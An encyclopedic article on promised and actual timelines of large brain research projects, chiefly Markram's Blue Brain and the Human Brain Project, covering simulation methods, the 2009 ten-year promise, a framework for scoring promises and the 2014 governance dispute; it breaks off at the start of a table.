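# Promised and actual timelines of large brain research projects

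## Background: what the projects set out to do and how a promise can be checked

In large brain research projects, many laboratories work towards one announced goal in neuroscience, usually with government money. Since 2005 the leaders of several such projects have told the public what they would produce and by when. The best known are the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, the Human Brain Project in the European Union, the BRAIN Initiative in the United States and several projects that map the wiring of nervous systems. Some leaders promised a simulated human brain and others promised maps or instruments, in sources as different as grant proposals and public lectures.

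The neuroscientist Henry Markram launched Blue Brain in 2005 at EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, to build computer models of brain tissue from laboratory data. He began with a small piece of rat cortex, the outer layer of the brain. The Swiss federal government paid for the work, but the project's statement on funding gives no total. The project ran until 2024, according to its *Timeline and Achievements*. Its best-known deadline came from a 2009 TED lecture, in which Markram promised to build a brain within ten years. In *The Markram Interviews Part Three*, Mackenzie later raised that promise and asked him whether he had failed.

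Markram also coordinated the Human Brain Project at its start. In January 2013 the European Commission chose it as one of two "flagship" research projects. EPFL's *The Human Brain Project Wins Top European Science Funding* said the project would last ten years, from 2013 to 2023, and estimated its cost at €1.19 billion. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), an expert evaluation for the Commission, reports that the EU had paid €607 million by 2023. That figure counts only EU money, whereas EPFL's estimate covered the whole project.

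The US government launched the BRAIN Initiative, which *The NIH BRAIN Initiative* (Mott, Gordon and Koroshetz, 2018) describes as a ten-year effort, on 2 April 2013. A working group of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, then wrote a plan called *BRAIN 2025*. NIH (2014) put its cost at $4.5 billion over ten years from fiscal year 2016, or $400 million a year for five years and $500 million a year for the next five. This was a recommendation, and Congress still had to approve the money.

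Two US mapping projects had narrower aims. NIH (2009) launched the Human Connectome Project with up to $6 million a year for five years. In 2010 it awarded $40 million, most of it for a five-year study of 1,200 healthy adults, according to *$40 Million Awarded to Trace Human Brain's Connections*, an announcement from NIMH, the NIH institute for mental health. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, launched Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS). It committed $100 million to three teams, each with its own five-year plan for studying one cubic millimetre of brain, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"*.

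| Project | Start | Funder | Promised sum | Promised end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain Project | 2005 | Swiss federal government | No total in its funding statement | 2019 for a simulated brain (2009 lecture) |
| Human Connectome Project | 2009 (awards in 2010) | NIH | $40 million | 2015 |
| Human Brain Project | 2013 | European Union, with national contributions | €1.19 billion (estimated cost) | 2023 |
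| BRAIN Initiative | 2013 (ten-year NIH plan from fiscal 2016) | NIH and other US agencies | $4.5 billion (NIH plan) | Fiscal 2025 |
| MICrONS | 2015 (call for proposals) | IARPA | $100 million | Five years after the teams began |

### Recording, mapping and simulating

Recording, one of the three kinds of work the projects combine, means measuring the activity of living neurons (nerve cells). In the patch clamp, the oldest method relevant here, a researcher presses the tip of a glass pipette against a cell's membrane and measures the voltage across it, one cell at a time. Newer methods record many individual cells at once in awake animals, and *BRAIN 2025* made large-scale recording one of its seven goals. Mott and colleagues still described a full record of the brain's activity, across all scales of space and time, as a daunting technical challenge.

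Mapping a nervous system means finding out which of its parts connect to which. The resulting map is called a connectome, a word used for two very different kinds of map. The Human Connectome Project used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) on living people. One form of it, diffusion MRI, tracks the movement of water through tissue to reveal the large fibre bundles that run between brain regions. Each thread in such an image contains hundreds of thousands of nerve fibres, as NIMH explained, so an MRI connectome, even of a thousand people, does not show individual synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal to each other. Electron-microscopy connectomics does map synapses. Researchers slice dead tissue very thinly, image the slices at nanometre resolution and trace every neuron and synapse through the stack. Software does most of the tracing, and people or other programs then correct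 its mistakes, a step known as proofreading.

Simulating a brain means writing equations for its parts and solving them on a computer. Blue Brain used detailed neuron models, which include the cell's branching shape and its ion channels, the molecular gates that let charged particles through the membrane. A point neuron model leaves out the shape and takes far less computing power. Both kinds of model also need the wiring, and in 2012 nobody could measure the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses. Markram conceded this in Scientific American's *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron* and proposed to work out the biological rules by which neurons connect, then have a supercomputer generate the wiring from them.

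The main scientific disagreement behind the simulation promises is whether such rules can substitute for measurement. In National Geographic's *Will We Ever… Simulate the Brain?* the modeller Erin McKiernan agreed with building from the bottom up but doubted the ten-year schedule. She pointed out that for many neurons, researchers do not know which ion channels are present, and they know even less about how the cells connect. Markram accepted that his team had only "a tiny, tiny fraction" of the data it needed, but argued that a unified model would show which gaps to fill first.

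The MICrONS teams measured activity and wiring in the same cubic millimetre of tissue, which contained about 100,000 neurons. According to IARPA's *MICrONS*, the purpose was better pattern-recognition software.

Neuron counts give an idea of how much each kind of work has to scale up. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, a fruit fly about 140,000 (over 450 times as many), a mouse about 70 million (500 times the fly's count) and a human about 86 billion (more than 1,200 times the mouse's). Estimates for the human brain differ by large numbers of neurons. Markram used 89 billion, and the difference of 3 billion is about forty times the number of neurons in a mouse brain. The MICrONS cube held roughly one seven-hundredth of a mouse's neurons.

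Computers also have to get faster. Markram estimated that a petascale machine, which performs 10^15 operations a second, could model a rat brain of 200 million neurons cell by cell, and that a human brain would need an exascale machine, which performs 10^18. He expected that speed by 2018 in *ERCIM News* and around 2020 in *Scientific American*. Faster machines shorten the calculation but don't supply the missing biological data.

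### What "simulate a brain" can mean

A simulation can match a brain in size, biological detail, overall activity or behaviour, and matching it in one way does not guarantee a match in the others.

Size is the easiest target to reach. In November 2012 IBM presented a simulation with 530 billion simple neurons, about six times as many as a human brain has. National Geographic wrote that it did "not very much". A modeller can exceed the human count by wiring point neurons together at random and still learn little about how brains work.

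Blue Brain aimed for a detailed simulation, starting with the cortical column, a cylinder of cortex about half a millimetre wide and 1.5 millimetres high that contains around 10,000 neurons in the rat. In 2008 the team gave its simulated column an electrical pulse. Spikes, the brief electrical signals of neurons, spread between the layers and oscillated as they do in slices of living tissue. This was a real test of the model, but only against slices, not a whole animal. Markram told National Geographic that he was not trying to make a machine behave like a human and that the aim was "to organise the data".

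Another approach models whole brain regions instead of single neurons. *The Virtual Brain*, a software platform, represents each region with one set of equations for the average activity of its cells, and a connection matrix links the regions. The model produces signals that researchers can compare with brain scans and electrical recordings from the scalp. Some such whole-brain models run on a laptop.

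Chris Eliasmith, a neuroscientist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, judges brain models by their behaviour. In *How to build large, multi-scale, functional brain models*, Eliasmith (2014) objected that the big models of the time showed no interesting psychological behaviour, which made them hard to compare with most of what is known about the brain. His own model, Spaun, has about 2.5 million neurons, fewer than one for every 30,000 in a human brain. It copies lists of numbers, does simple arithmetic and, like people, remembers the start and end of a list best.

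A later study, *Imitating and exploring the human brain's resting and task-performing states*, compared simulated activity with real brain activity, both at rest and during tasks. It found that the two became more similar as the model came closer to the brain in neuron number, connections per neuron and architecture. Outsiders can use a similarity score of this kind to judge how good a simulation is, which they can't do if it is only described as "realistic".

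The most demanding meaning of simulating a brain is whole brain emulation, a simulation accurate enough to reproduce the behaviour of one particular brain. Markram's 2012 "litmus test" was less demanding. He proposed connecting the simulated brain to a simulated body in a virtual environment to see whether it could learn skills, which would test for behaviour in general, not the behaviour of a given individual.

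A project can therefore keep a promise in one sense but not in another. The Human Brain Project gave up simulating the human brain at the level of cells but kept its models of whole-brain activity, according to *In Silico, Computer Simulations from Neurons up to the Whole Brain*, a commentary on a film about the simulations. Whether the project simulated a human brain depends on whether that means simulating its cells or modeling whole-brain activity.

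### Scoring a promise

A fair check starts from the original wording of the promise. It records who made the promise, in what kind of text, what they promised to deliver, the date, and whether an outsider could check the result.

The kind of text matters because the same people promise different things to different audiences. In May 2006 Boston University's *Mind over matter* reported a talk in which Markram expected to need up to two more years for the rat column and cautioned that the whole brain might not be finished "in our lifetime". Three years later, in his TED lecture, he said the whole brain would take ten years. A 2010 flyer from the Human Brain Project offered only the technologies "needed to simulate and understand the human brain". The 2012 magazine article said scientists "could" be running the first human-brain simulations by the end of the decade. Markram has since attributed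 part of the misunderstanding to the TED format, which he said requires speaking very generally.

That defence has some merit. A grant proposal or an official plan deserves more weight than a lecture, because reviewers judge it and money depends on it. But lectures and magazine articles also shape what the public and politicians expect, so they belong in the record, each scored separately and with its hedges intact. Conditions belong there too. Markram wrote that his goal was achievable only with enough funding, and NIH made its estimate subject to Congress. A funding shortfall should be noted beside the verdict as an explanation, but it does not change the verdict.

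Whether an outsider can check a promise depends mostly on the deliverable. Anyone can count 1,200 scanned adults or measure a cubic millimetre of tissue, but there is no agreed test for "reverse-engineering the algorithms of the brain", which was the other half of the MICrONS aim. *BRAIN 2025* is precise about money and years but vague about results. One of its goals is to generate circuit diagrams at resolutions "from synapses to the whole brain", but it does not specify which brain or how complete the diagrams should be. When only the project itself can judge whether it succeeded, a favourable judgement is weaker evidence of success.

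There are four possible verdicts:

- **Delivered:** the thing described in the original text exists, and it arrived by the date.
- **Delivered late:** it exists but arrived after the date.
- **Replaced:** the project's leaders gave up the stated goal and worked towards a different one.
- **Not delivered:** the date has passed, nothing matches the description, and no other goal took its place.

The Human Brain Project shows why "replaced" needs its own category. In its grant proposal, the project aimed to build a computing infrastructure for brain research "and ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". When Pipa and colleagues assessed the project in 2024, they gave only the infrastructure as its specific objective. The infrastructure was in the proposal, so its completion counts as a delivery, but someone who read only the assessment would not know that emulation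 had also been a goal.

### Terms for judging forecasts

The planning fallacy is the tendency to predict that a project will take less time than similar past projects took, even when the planner knows how long those took. Suppose a family lists the jobs needed for a new kitchen, adds up the days and expects it to take six weeks, although every neighbour's kitchen took about twelve. Their estimate is an inside view, a forecast based on the project's own plan. An outside view is a forecast based on how long similar past projects took, which here would be twelve weeks. Those past projects, in this case the neighbours' kitchens, are called the reference class.

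The schedule ratio is the actual time divided by the promised time. If a kitchen promised in six weeks is ready after twelve, the ratio is 2. If it is still unfinished after fifteen, the ratio is at least 2.5 and rises until the work ends. Likewise, a ten-year promise made in 2009 with no result by December 2026 has a ratio of at least 1.7.

Goal drift happens when another goal replaces a project's stated goal during its run and people judge success against the new one. For example, a family renovating a kitchen gives up on moving the sink, puts up new cupboards and celebrates finishing on time. Openly revising a goal is not drift as long as the old goal stays on the record. *BRAIN 2025* expected that its recommendations would need re-examination, and NIH (2019) describes a second working group that re-examined them. This would become drift only if later assessors forgot the 2014 goals and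 judged the initiative against the newer ones.

Strategic misrepresentation means deliberately understating cost or time to win funding, as when a builder who expects a job to take twelve weeks quotes six to get it. From the outside it looks just like the planning fallacy, since both produce a short forecast and a late finish. Telling them apart requires evidence of what the planner believed when making the promise.

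A weakness of the outside view is that someone has to choose the reference class, the past projects used for comparison. Markram and Francis Collins, then director of NIH, both compared their projects with the Human Genome Project, which produced something anyone could check, a DNA sequence of roughly known length. There is no agreed test for when a simulated brain is complete, so a forecast based on the genome project's record will probably be too optimistic.

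## Blue Brain and the promise to simulate a human brain in ten years, 2005 to 2013

In 2009, Markram told a lecture audience that his team could build a brain within ten years. His one finished result at the time was a computer model of a cortical column from a young rat. He argued that the same procedure, run on bigger computers, would produce a whole brain.

### How Blue Brain built a cortical column

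In his 2009 TED lecture, *A brain in a supercomputer*, Markram said his team had spent fifteen years taking apart the neocortex, the main part of the cortex. He compared the work to cataloguing the number, shapes and positions of the trees in a piece of rainforest. Researchers recorded the electrical behaviour of single cells with the patch clamp and rebuilt the cells' branching shapes in three dimensions on a computer. According to Waldrop's 2012 news report for *Nature*, *$1.3B 'Brain in a Box' Project Faces Skepticism*, Markram's initial data set included results from some 20,000 experiments in many laboratories. It covered the cells' shapes, electrical properties and synapse positions, and some of the genes the cells expressed.

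Markram gave different figures for the number of cells his team had rebuilt. In the lecture he spoke of digital models of "tens of thousands" of neurons, but in his Scientific American article he wrote that the team had reconstructed "hundreds" (Markram, 2012). He may have been counting model cells in the lecture and cells traced from tissue in the article.

The team then built a working electrical model of each type of cell. *The Blue Brain Project* (2007), a conference abstract from the team, lists data on gene expression, ion channels, cell shape and electrical recordings as the inputs. Equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley developed in Cambridge describe how charged particles flowing through the channels produce a spike. A modeller adjusts the number and placement of the channels until the model cell fires as the recorded cell did. Markram started at this level because ion channels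 determine when a neuron fires.

A good fit does not prove that a model is right. In a journal editorial, *The Beauty and the Beast*, Bernard (2021) recalled that he could make his first project, a computer model of the cerebellum, behave as he wished by tweaking its parameters.

Next the researchers placed the cells. A column crosses the six layers of the neocortex, and each layer has its own mix of the few hundred neuron types. The team worked out the proportions for each layer, which gave it what Markram called a "recipe" for a column in a newborn rat.

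The connections were harder, because nobody had measured them all. When software packs 10,000 branching cells into one small cylinder, the branches cross in millions of places, and a synapse can form at each crossing. Real neurons are selective about their partners, so the team allowed the model cells to connect only in the ways that real ones do. The wiring was therefore a statistical reconstruction of the connections a young rat's column might have, not a map of the connections in any actual rat. *Reverse-Engineering the Brain*, a set of project slides by Markram and Schürmann, gives the planned number of synapses in the column as 30 million, although Markram mentioned 10 million in the lecture.

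Markram cited one piece of evidence that the rules worked. When his team swapped neurons, moved them, or used more or fewer of them, the individual connections changed but the circuit's overall pattern stayed the same. This means the rules give stable output, but only measured wiring could show whether that output matches real tissue.

The team ran the model with each neuron on its own processor. Markram told the TED audience that simulating one neuron takes about one laptop's worth of computing, so a column takes 10,000 laptops' worth. IBM's Blue Gene supercomputer provided that much in a machine the size of a refrigerator.

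Finally, the researchers compared the running model with experiments. If the two disagreed, they checked the data and revised the rules; otherwise, they added data and enlarged the model. By 2012 they were rebuilding the column every week. The electrical pulse they gave the column in 2008 was a test of this kind. Markram stressed that the team had not programmed in the oscillations that followed, and that the circuit stayed active after the pulse ended.

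One objection to the whole procedure is that the team pooled measurements from many animals. Different combinations of channels and synapses can produce the same behaviour, which biologists call degeneracy. Two rats may therefore reach the same result with different settings, and a model that mixes their settings may match neither. Summarising several colleagues' comments on the project, Bernard put the chance of building a working brain from parameters measured in different animals at "close to 0". Markram replied to doubts about detail that the comparison with tissue would reveal gaps and errors, and that new data would correct them.

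### From one neuron to 100 columns

Blue Brain began in 2005, when EPFL installed its Blue Gene computer. By Markram's account, modelling a single neuron at that time took a powerful computer and a three-year PhD project. He told an audience in Boston in 2006 that he had approached IBM five years earlier, which was too early, and had gone back about a year and a half before the talk, when the company had a computer with enough processors.

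By the end of 2005 the team had combined the relevant data into a single-neuron model. In May 2006 Markram expected the column to take up to two more years. *Out of the Blue* (Lehrer, 2008), a magazine article from March 2008, reported that the column was already running, with about 10,000 neurons and 30 million synapses. According to TED's profile of Markram, the first phase ended in 2007, while his 2012 article gives 2008 as the date for the column. Based on Lehrer's date, the team met the 2006 forecast, and the schedule ratio was no more than 1.

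That success made the larger promise easier to believe. Terry Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, had said that Blue Brain was "bound to fail", but Lehrer wrote in 2008 that the sceptics had mostly been wrong. Markram told him, "Now we just have to scale it up."

By February 2012 the team had simulated 100 connected columns, or about a million neurons, on a newer Blue Gene. The simulation had grown a hundredfold in roughly four years, but its scientific results were harder to identify. When asked what the model had revealed, Markram mentioned the statistical distribution of synapses in a column, but his team had not yet published this result, so other scientists could not check it. He told Waldrop that most of the effort had gone into software and infrastructure to make the model useful to other neuroscientists, including tools for turning data into simulations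 and a website on ion channels that had collected about 180,000 abstracts.

In 2011 the Swiss board that oversees EPFL and its sister institute in Zurich endorsed Blue Brain after a favourable review by four experts, two of them outspoken sceptics of Markram's approach. It asked the Swiss parliament for 75 million Swiss francs for 2013 to 2016, more than ten times the project's budget at the time.

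### How the promise changed from text to text

Blue Brain's early documents were cautious about simulating the whole brain. In *The Blue Brain Project*, the article that introduced the project to neuroscientists, Markram (2006) argued that the time was right to "start building" biologically accurate models. The same year, he told an audience in Boston that the project was "probably going to outlive all of us". Dean's *Blue Brain*, a blog post based on press reports, offers weak evidence of an earlier ten-year figure. Dean wrote that the project's architects expected to need a further ten years for their "brain simulation", but the post is mainly about a single column, so the phrase may refer only to simulating that column.

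Markram made the famous version of the promise on 22 July 2009 at the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford, according to Orbiter (2019). He opened by saying that the mission was to build a "detailed, realistic computer model of the human brain" and that his team was already scaling up from its proof of concept in rodents. He closed by saying that building a brain was not impossible and that "we can do it within 10 years". If the team succeeded, he said, it would send a hologram to TED in ten years to talk to the audience.

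His only hedge was the "if". He did not make the date depend on funding, as he did three years later, and he gave the audience no test for judging success. The hologram was plainly a flourish, but it suggested a simulated brain that could hold a conversation, which is much harder than making a column oscillate like a slice of tissue. TED's profile of him also gave a nearer goal, that he would "soon" simulate a whole rat brain in real time.

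A 2010 Scientific American article repeated the promise in a slightly stronger form, quoting Markram as saying in 2009 that it was possible to build "a human brain" in ten years. The transcript of the lecture has only "a brain", although his opening words make clear he meant a human one. The article also describes a dispute over what counts as simulating a brain. In November 2009, four months after the Oxford lecture, the IBM researcher Dharmendra Modha announced a simulation of a cat's brain, and Markram publicly challenged the claim.

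In December 2009 the European Union announced that it would put about €1 billion into each of two Flagship projects. Markram had sat on the 27-member advisory group that endorsed the scheme, and he quickly organised an entry. In their Human Brain Project proposal of 20 October 2010, he and his partners wrote that the main goal was "to pave the way to simulating the complete human brain". This wording did not commit them to completing a simulation, and they set no date for one.

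In other respects they proposed more than Markram had in Oxford. They aimed to "completely solve the technological challenges" of simulating the brain down to the level of molecules. They also planned to design and build an exascale supercomputer, because they expected a complete human model to need machines at least a thousand times more powerful than the largest of 2010. They would model the rat, mouse, cat and monkey before the human brain, applying principles from each species to the next. To save computing power, they would simulate highly active neurons in fine detail and quieter ones more coarsely.

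The applicants also proposed to test their models by comparing the behaviour of model neurons, circuits and brains with existing experimental data. They ultimately planned to connect the models to robots and compare the robots' memory and intelligence with those of animals and people. Rats can steer around obstacles and remember where a reward is in ordinary laboratory mazes, but the applicants acknowledged that a detailed model that could do either would be "a major breakthrough".

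In 2011 the project became one of six candidates to receive seed money for a full proposal. The official description of this preparatory stage on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, stated that the goal would require breakthroughs in mathematics and software and a supercomputing facility "more powerful than any before", then added, "This is all possible." The project's leaders, including Markram and Meier, described it more modestly that year in *Introducing the Human Brain Project*, which promised an integrated strategy for understanding the brain and a research platform to bring the data together.

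By 2012 the official goal was to build infrastructure. In its report to the European Commission that year, later quoted in the Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, the consortium wrote that the project "should lay the technical foundations for a new model of ICT-based brain research" (ICT is information and communication technology). New treatments and brain-like computers were to follow from a wider community effort. The Human Brain Project (2013) added on its website that research platforms would open to the scientific community within thirty months. A growing share of the budget would go to groups outside the original consortium, working on themes of their own choosing.

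Markram wrote more freely for the general public. In his June 2012 article, he gave several dates for simulating a human brain. He wrote in the main text that scientists "could" be running the first simulations by the end of the decade. According to a summary box on the first page, by 2020 digital brains "may" represent the inner workings of "a single brain cell or even the whole brain", a range from one cell to about 89 billion. The chart shows a complete human brain in 2023. Near the end, in a passage on ethics, he acknowledged that a tool to simulate the human brain might be "a long way off".

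Markram's statements about detail conflict in the same way. Early in the article he described a model that would reproduce the brain "down to the level of molecules", but later he wrote that even an exascale computer would leave a molecular simulation of the human brain "beyond our reach". The 2010 applicants had named the molecular level as their aim, so by 2012 Markram had conceded that the machine they planned to build could not reach it for a whole human brain.

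The press release on the project's selection in January 2013, reproduced on the website History of Information, describes the goal as combining existing knowledge and reconstructing the brain "piece by piece" in computer models and simulations. This goal is stronger than the infrastructure goal of 2012 but weaker than the Oxford promise, because a partial reconstruction would meet it.

### The dated chart of 2012

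The chart "More Computer = More Brain" in Markram's article is the most specific version of the promise, because it gives a size and a year for each stage. The last column below is calculated from the sizes in the chart.

| Year | Stage | Size in the chart | Increase over the stage before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Single-neuron model | 1 neuron | |
| 2008 | Column in the neocortex | 10,000 neurons | 10,000 times |
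| 2011 | Cortical mesocircuit (a group of linked columns) | 100 columns | 100 times |
| 2014 | Complete rodent brain | 100 mesocircuits | 100 times |
| 2023 | Complete human brain | 1,000 rodent brains | 1,000 times |

According to the credit line, the chart came from Waldrop's report in *Nature* four months earlier, so it was a magazine graphic rather than part of a grant proposal. But it appeared in an article under Markram's name, and the caption attributes the plan for whole-brain simulations to the Human Brain Project. When the chart appeared in 2012, the first three stages were in the past, and Waldrop's report confirms them. The last two were forecasts, with the complete rodent brain due in 2014.

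The chart plots computing speed against computer memory. Markram also based his dates on computing power, which was doubling about every 18 months. At that rate, the exascale machines needed to simulate a human brain could arrive by the 2020s, and he thought neuroscientists should be ready for them.

Markram's timeline assumed that biological knowledge would keep pace with computing power, and he had reasons to think it could. He saw the neocortex as one module, the column, that evolution had copied about a million times until the skull ran out of room. If so, modelling one column would teach a team most of what it needed to model the rest. He also held that all mammal brains follow common rules with variations between species, so a rodent model could serve as a template for the human one.

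The repeated-module argument covers only part of the brain. The article's illustration includes the hippocampus and the amygdala, which are not made of neocortical columns. Blue Brain's recipe described a column in one species at one age. Simulating a complete rodent brain by 2014 would have required recipes for every other region within two years, but collecting the data for the column had taken well over a decade.

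Markram answered that the project would not need to measure everything. Much of the data already existed, scattered over papers, databases and hospital archives. According to Horizon 2020 Projects' *Thinking of the future*, researchers would identify which of the missing data they had to measure and predict the rest from what was already known. One method would predict a neuron's structure and behaviour from its genes. In the 2012 article, Markram listed this as one of his team's current goals, so a method that the schedule depended on was still unfinished.

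Computing power alone also made the schedule tight. Going from a petaflop to an exaflop is a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, which would take fifteen years at 18 months each. Counting from the petascale machines Markram described in 2012, exaflop machines would arrive in about 2027. His own estimates of 2018 and around 2020 required faster growth or a starting point several years earlier.

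Exascale machines would also leave less computing power for each cell. An exaflop shared among 89 billion neurons gives each about 11 million operations a second. According to the chart's caption, computers ran at teraflop speeds when the team built the column, and one teraflop shared among 10,000 neurons gives each 100 million. If the column used the whole machine, a human simulation would have a ninth of the power per neuron, or less. The team could make up the difference with more efficient software, by running the simulation slower than real time, or by using coarser models for quiet neurons, as the 2010 proposal suggested. With coarser models, though, the simulation would no longer be the 2008 column repeated on a larger scale.

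These objections show that the chart's dates depended on steps that the chart left out and that better computers would not accomplish. They do not show that simulating a human brain was impossible.

### The Bern meeting

Neuroscientists had made several of these points to Markram in person five months before the article appeared, at a Swiss Academy of Sciences meeting in Bern on 20 January 2012. The meeting was officially an overview of large-scale computer modelling in neuroscience. Waldrop reported that in practice it was researchers' first real chance to question Markram about the Human Brain Project, which one of them called "crap".

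Rodney Douglas, co-director of the Institute for Neuroinformatics in Zurich, objected to concentrating so much money on one idea. He argued that the field needs "as many different people expressing as many different ideas as possible" because scientists know so little about the brain. He accepted that visionaries sometimes drive progress, but asked what would happen if they were "passionately wrong". Markram had begun his research career as a student in Douglas's laboratory in Cape Town.

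Kevan Martin, the institute's other director, wrote in an e-mail that the simulated column had no input from the senses, no output to the rest of the brain and almost no interesting behaviour. He said it was "certainly not the case" that Markram had simulated a column as it works in a whole animal. Markram's account partly supports Martin, since the simulation was compared with slices of tissue.

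Martin could not imagine researchers obtaining this level of detail for "more than a few regions of the rodent brain in the next decade". He thought complete brains of a fruit fly, zebrafish, songbird, mouse or monkey were further off still. His decade ended in early 2022, while the chart showed a complete rodent brain in 2014, so the two men's forecasts differed by at least eight years. A later section compares both forecasts with the evidence.

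Other modellers at the meeting questioned whether so much detail was useful even if Markram could achieve it. Most of them worked with simple model neurons and studied functions such as pattern recognition. They argued that a model that included every ion channel might be as hard to understand as the brain itself.

Markram answered the call for diversity by saying that nobody else in the field had a plan for understanding the brain as a whole, and that his own was to "build unifying models". He answered the complaint that the column did little by saying that his team was always adding capabilities. He rejected simpler models, arguing that a modeller who leaves out biological detail cannot be sure that the model's behaviour relates to how the brain works. He also said that the fear of a closed project was unfounded, because anyone would be able to use the finished facility to build models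 at any level of detail.

Markram's reply about the column was the weakest, because he answered Martin's question about the present by talking about the future. His defence of detail was stronger, and the doubt he raised applied to the critics' models too. But that argument supports building detailed models, not finishing a complete one by a certain date.

Markram also denied that he had cultivated hype. "I have never said that the HBP would replace animal experiments," he told one questioner. The wording of the documents mostly supports him. The 2010 applicants promised a "drastic reduction" in the use of animals, not replacement, although he had also told the TED audience that "we cannot keep doing animal experimentation forever". Critics objected to the impression he left. Another researcher from the Zurich institute predicted that in ten years, when the implied predictions failed, politicians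 would say, "But you promised!" and the whole field would be in trouble.

The critics had interests of their own. As host country, Switzerland would have to pay a substantial part of the cost, and researchers in Zurich feared that the project would take money from other work. Martin admitted that without the Human Brain Project the quarrel would have been a storm in "the professors' teacups". These interests are a reason to treat the critics' remarks about Markram's motives with some care, but they matter less for Martin's forecast, which anyone can check.

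Markram ended by saying, without giving a date, that simulation-based research was "an inevitability" and would happen even if someone stopped him. He said he would continue with Blue Brain if the European Union turned the project down, although a full brain simulation might then take a lot longer.

### Whether the promise was ever a contract

The EU's public descriptions of its agreements with the project do not list simulating a human brain within ten years as an obligation. The first grant agreement covered only an opening "ramp-up phase", which CORDIS lists as the first 36 months of a ten-year project. For that phase, the partners agreed to build first versions of six computing platforms, for neuroinformatics, brain simulation, high-performance computing, medical informatics, neuromorphic computing (hardware that imitates neural circuits) and neurorobotics. They also agreed to set up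 a European institute for theoretical neuroscience, complete pilot projects and build a community of users. The same description includes the aim of "ultimately" emulating the brain's computational capabilities, but gives no date.

The later framework agreement came closer to a promise about the brain itself. According to *HBP FPA*, a summary by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, one of the partners, the platforms would provide "high-fidelity reconstructions of the mouse and human brains". This was a demanding deliverable, but the summary gives no measure of fidelity and no date by which a whole brain would run. Emulation is again the "ultimate" aim.

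The ten-year promise came from Markram's lecture, and the 2023 date from a magazine chart. The EU paid for platforms, but Markram spoke for both Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, and journalists treated them as one project. When the Commission announced the award, National Geographic wrote that Markram had claimed for years that he could simulate a human brain within a decade, and that the Commission had now "told him to prove it".

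The Commission had not asked for such proof, but the project was still expected to provide it. In 2014 several hundred scientists threatened in an open letter to boycott the project, and mediators later judged it "overly ambitious in relation to the simulation of the whole human brain", according to the World Economic Forum's *What will we learn from the Human Brain Project* (2015).

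## The Human Brain Project from launch to final assessment, 2013 to 2024

The Human Brain Project began in October 2013, with Markram as coordinator and EPFL as the lead institution. By then its contract already differed from the proposal that had won the flagship competition. Yves Frégnac, a French neuroscientist who took part in the first phase, writes in *Flagship Afterthoughts* (2023) that the version Markram and EPFL agreed with the Commission in 2012 gave more weight to databases and supercomputing and less to brain research. He thinks the negotiators were probably accommodating the Commission's information-technology directorate.

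The project had also lost some of the theorists it needed. The Bernstein centres, a German network for computational neuroscience, and the Gatsby unit in London withdrew just before the grant began, after a 2011 conflict with Markram over the research plan.

### The dispute over cognitive neuroscience

Markram ran the project with two other directors, his EPFL colleague Richard Frackowiak and Karlheinz Meier, who had coordinated earlier European projects on brain-inspired computers. At a meeting in Paris in March 2014, the three removed cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces perception, memory and decisions, from the core project. Stanislas Dehaene led the project's work in that field. Alain Destexhe, a founding member of the project who hosted the meeting, wrote in *In Silico, Computer Simulations from Neurons up to the Whole Brain* that nearly half of the project opposed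 the decision and that the directors forced it through for reasons that are "still obscure today". Markram blamed a dispute over how to divide the funding, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, a reprint of an August 2023 *Nature* article.

Frégnac and Laurent (2014), in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, reported that the programme's 18 principal investigators, including its director, resigned. The directors planned to end research on monkeys and to limit new experiments mainly to human brain imaging and atlases.

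The objection to these plans was partly scientific. To check whether a simulated circuit works properly, modellers must compare it with measurements of what real circuits do while an animal sees, remembers or decides. An atlas shows where cell types and active genes are, but not what the cells do. Frégnac and Laurent argued that building a massive database for simulations without repeatedly testing hypotheses in experiments was "at best, a waste of time and money".

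On 7 July 2014 neuroscientists sent the Commission an open letter asking it to evaluate the project's governance and scientific approach and calling for an independent external steering committee. By September more than 750 people had signed, including Gilles Laurent, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research in Frankfurt.

The way the Commission funded flagships gave the signatories leverage. It expected to pay about €430 million, mostly to a core team. Scientists elsewhere in Europe had to raise the rest of the €1 billion from sources such as national and regional agencies, and the project's managers would then choose which of them to accept as partners. The signatories pledged not to join these partnering projects. If enough of them kept the pledge, the project would lose money and the experimental data it needed for its databases.

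Frégnac and Laurent also criticized the Commission for leaving nearly all decisions about design and management to one university and three scientists. In the other flagship, on graphene, the leaders of all the sub-projects sat on the executive board. They feared that some Human Brain Project partners had never seen the 180-page draft agreement for the next phase.

Frackowiak defended the project as "a CERN for the brain", after the European particle-physics laboratory. Frégnac and Laurent replied that physicists at CERN share large instruments and use them to test carefully constructed hypotheses, and that nothing in the Human Brain Project was comparable. They wrote that the Commission could remove neuroscience and make the project purely technological, split it into two projects, or bring experimental neuroscience back under different management. The mediators later chose something close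 to the last option.

Neither man was neutral, since Laurent had signed the letter and both worked in the kind of neuroscience that the directors were cutting. But Destexhe agrees with them on this point, even though he thinks ego or personal conflict with Markram motivated many of the project's critics. He wrote that a three-person leadership was inappropriate for so large a project and that the expulsion badly damaged its relations with neuroscientists.

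### Mediation and a new leadership

The project's board of directors formally began mediation in September 2014. A committee of 27 people from inside and outside the project had to propose a new governance structure and a more balanced scientific programme. In February 2015 the board voted to disband the three-person executive committee and replace it with a larger board.

Pipa and colleagues date the mediators' report to 15 March 2014. This cannot be right, because by their own account the mediation began six months later, in response to a letter from that July. The press release they cite for the report has a date of October 2015 in its web address. They probably mistyped the year, as 15 March 2015 would fit the other events.

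The mediators made six scientific recommendations. Three sources show what the project's leaders did about them: the 2024 assessment by Pipa and colleagues; *HBP At The Halfway Point* (Mortensen, 2018), a set of slides by the project's director general at the time; and CORDIS's *Human Brain Project Specific Grant Agreement 2*, the official report on 2018 to 2020.

| Recommendation | What followed |
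|---|---|
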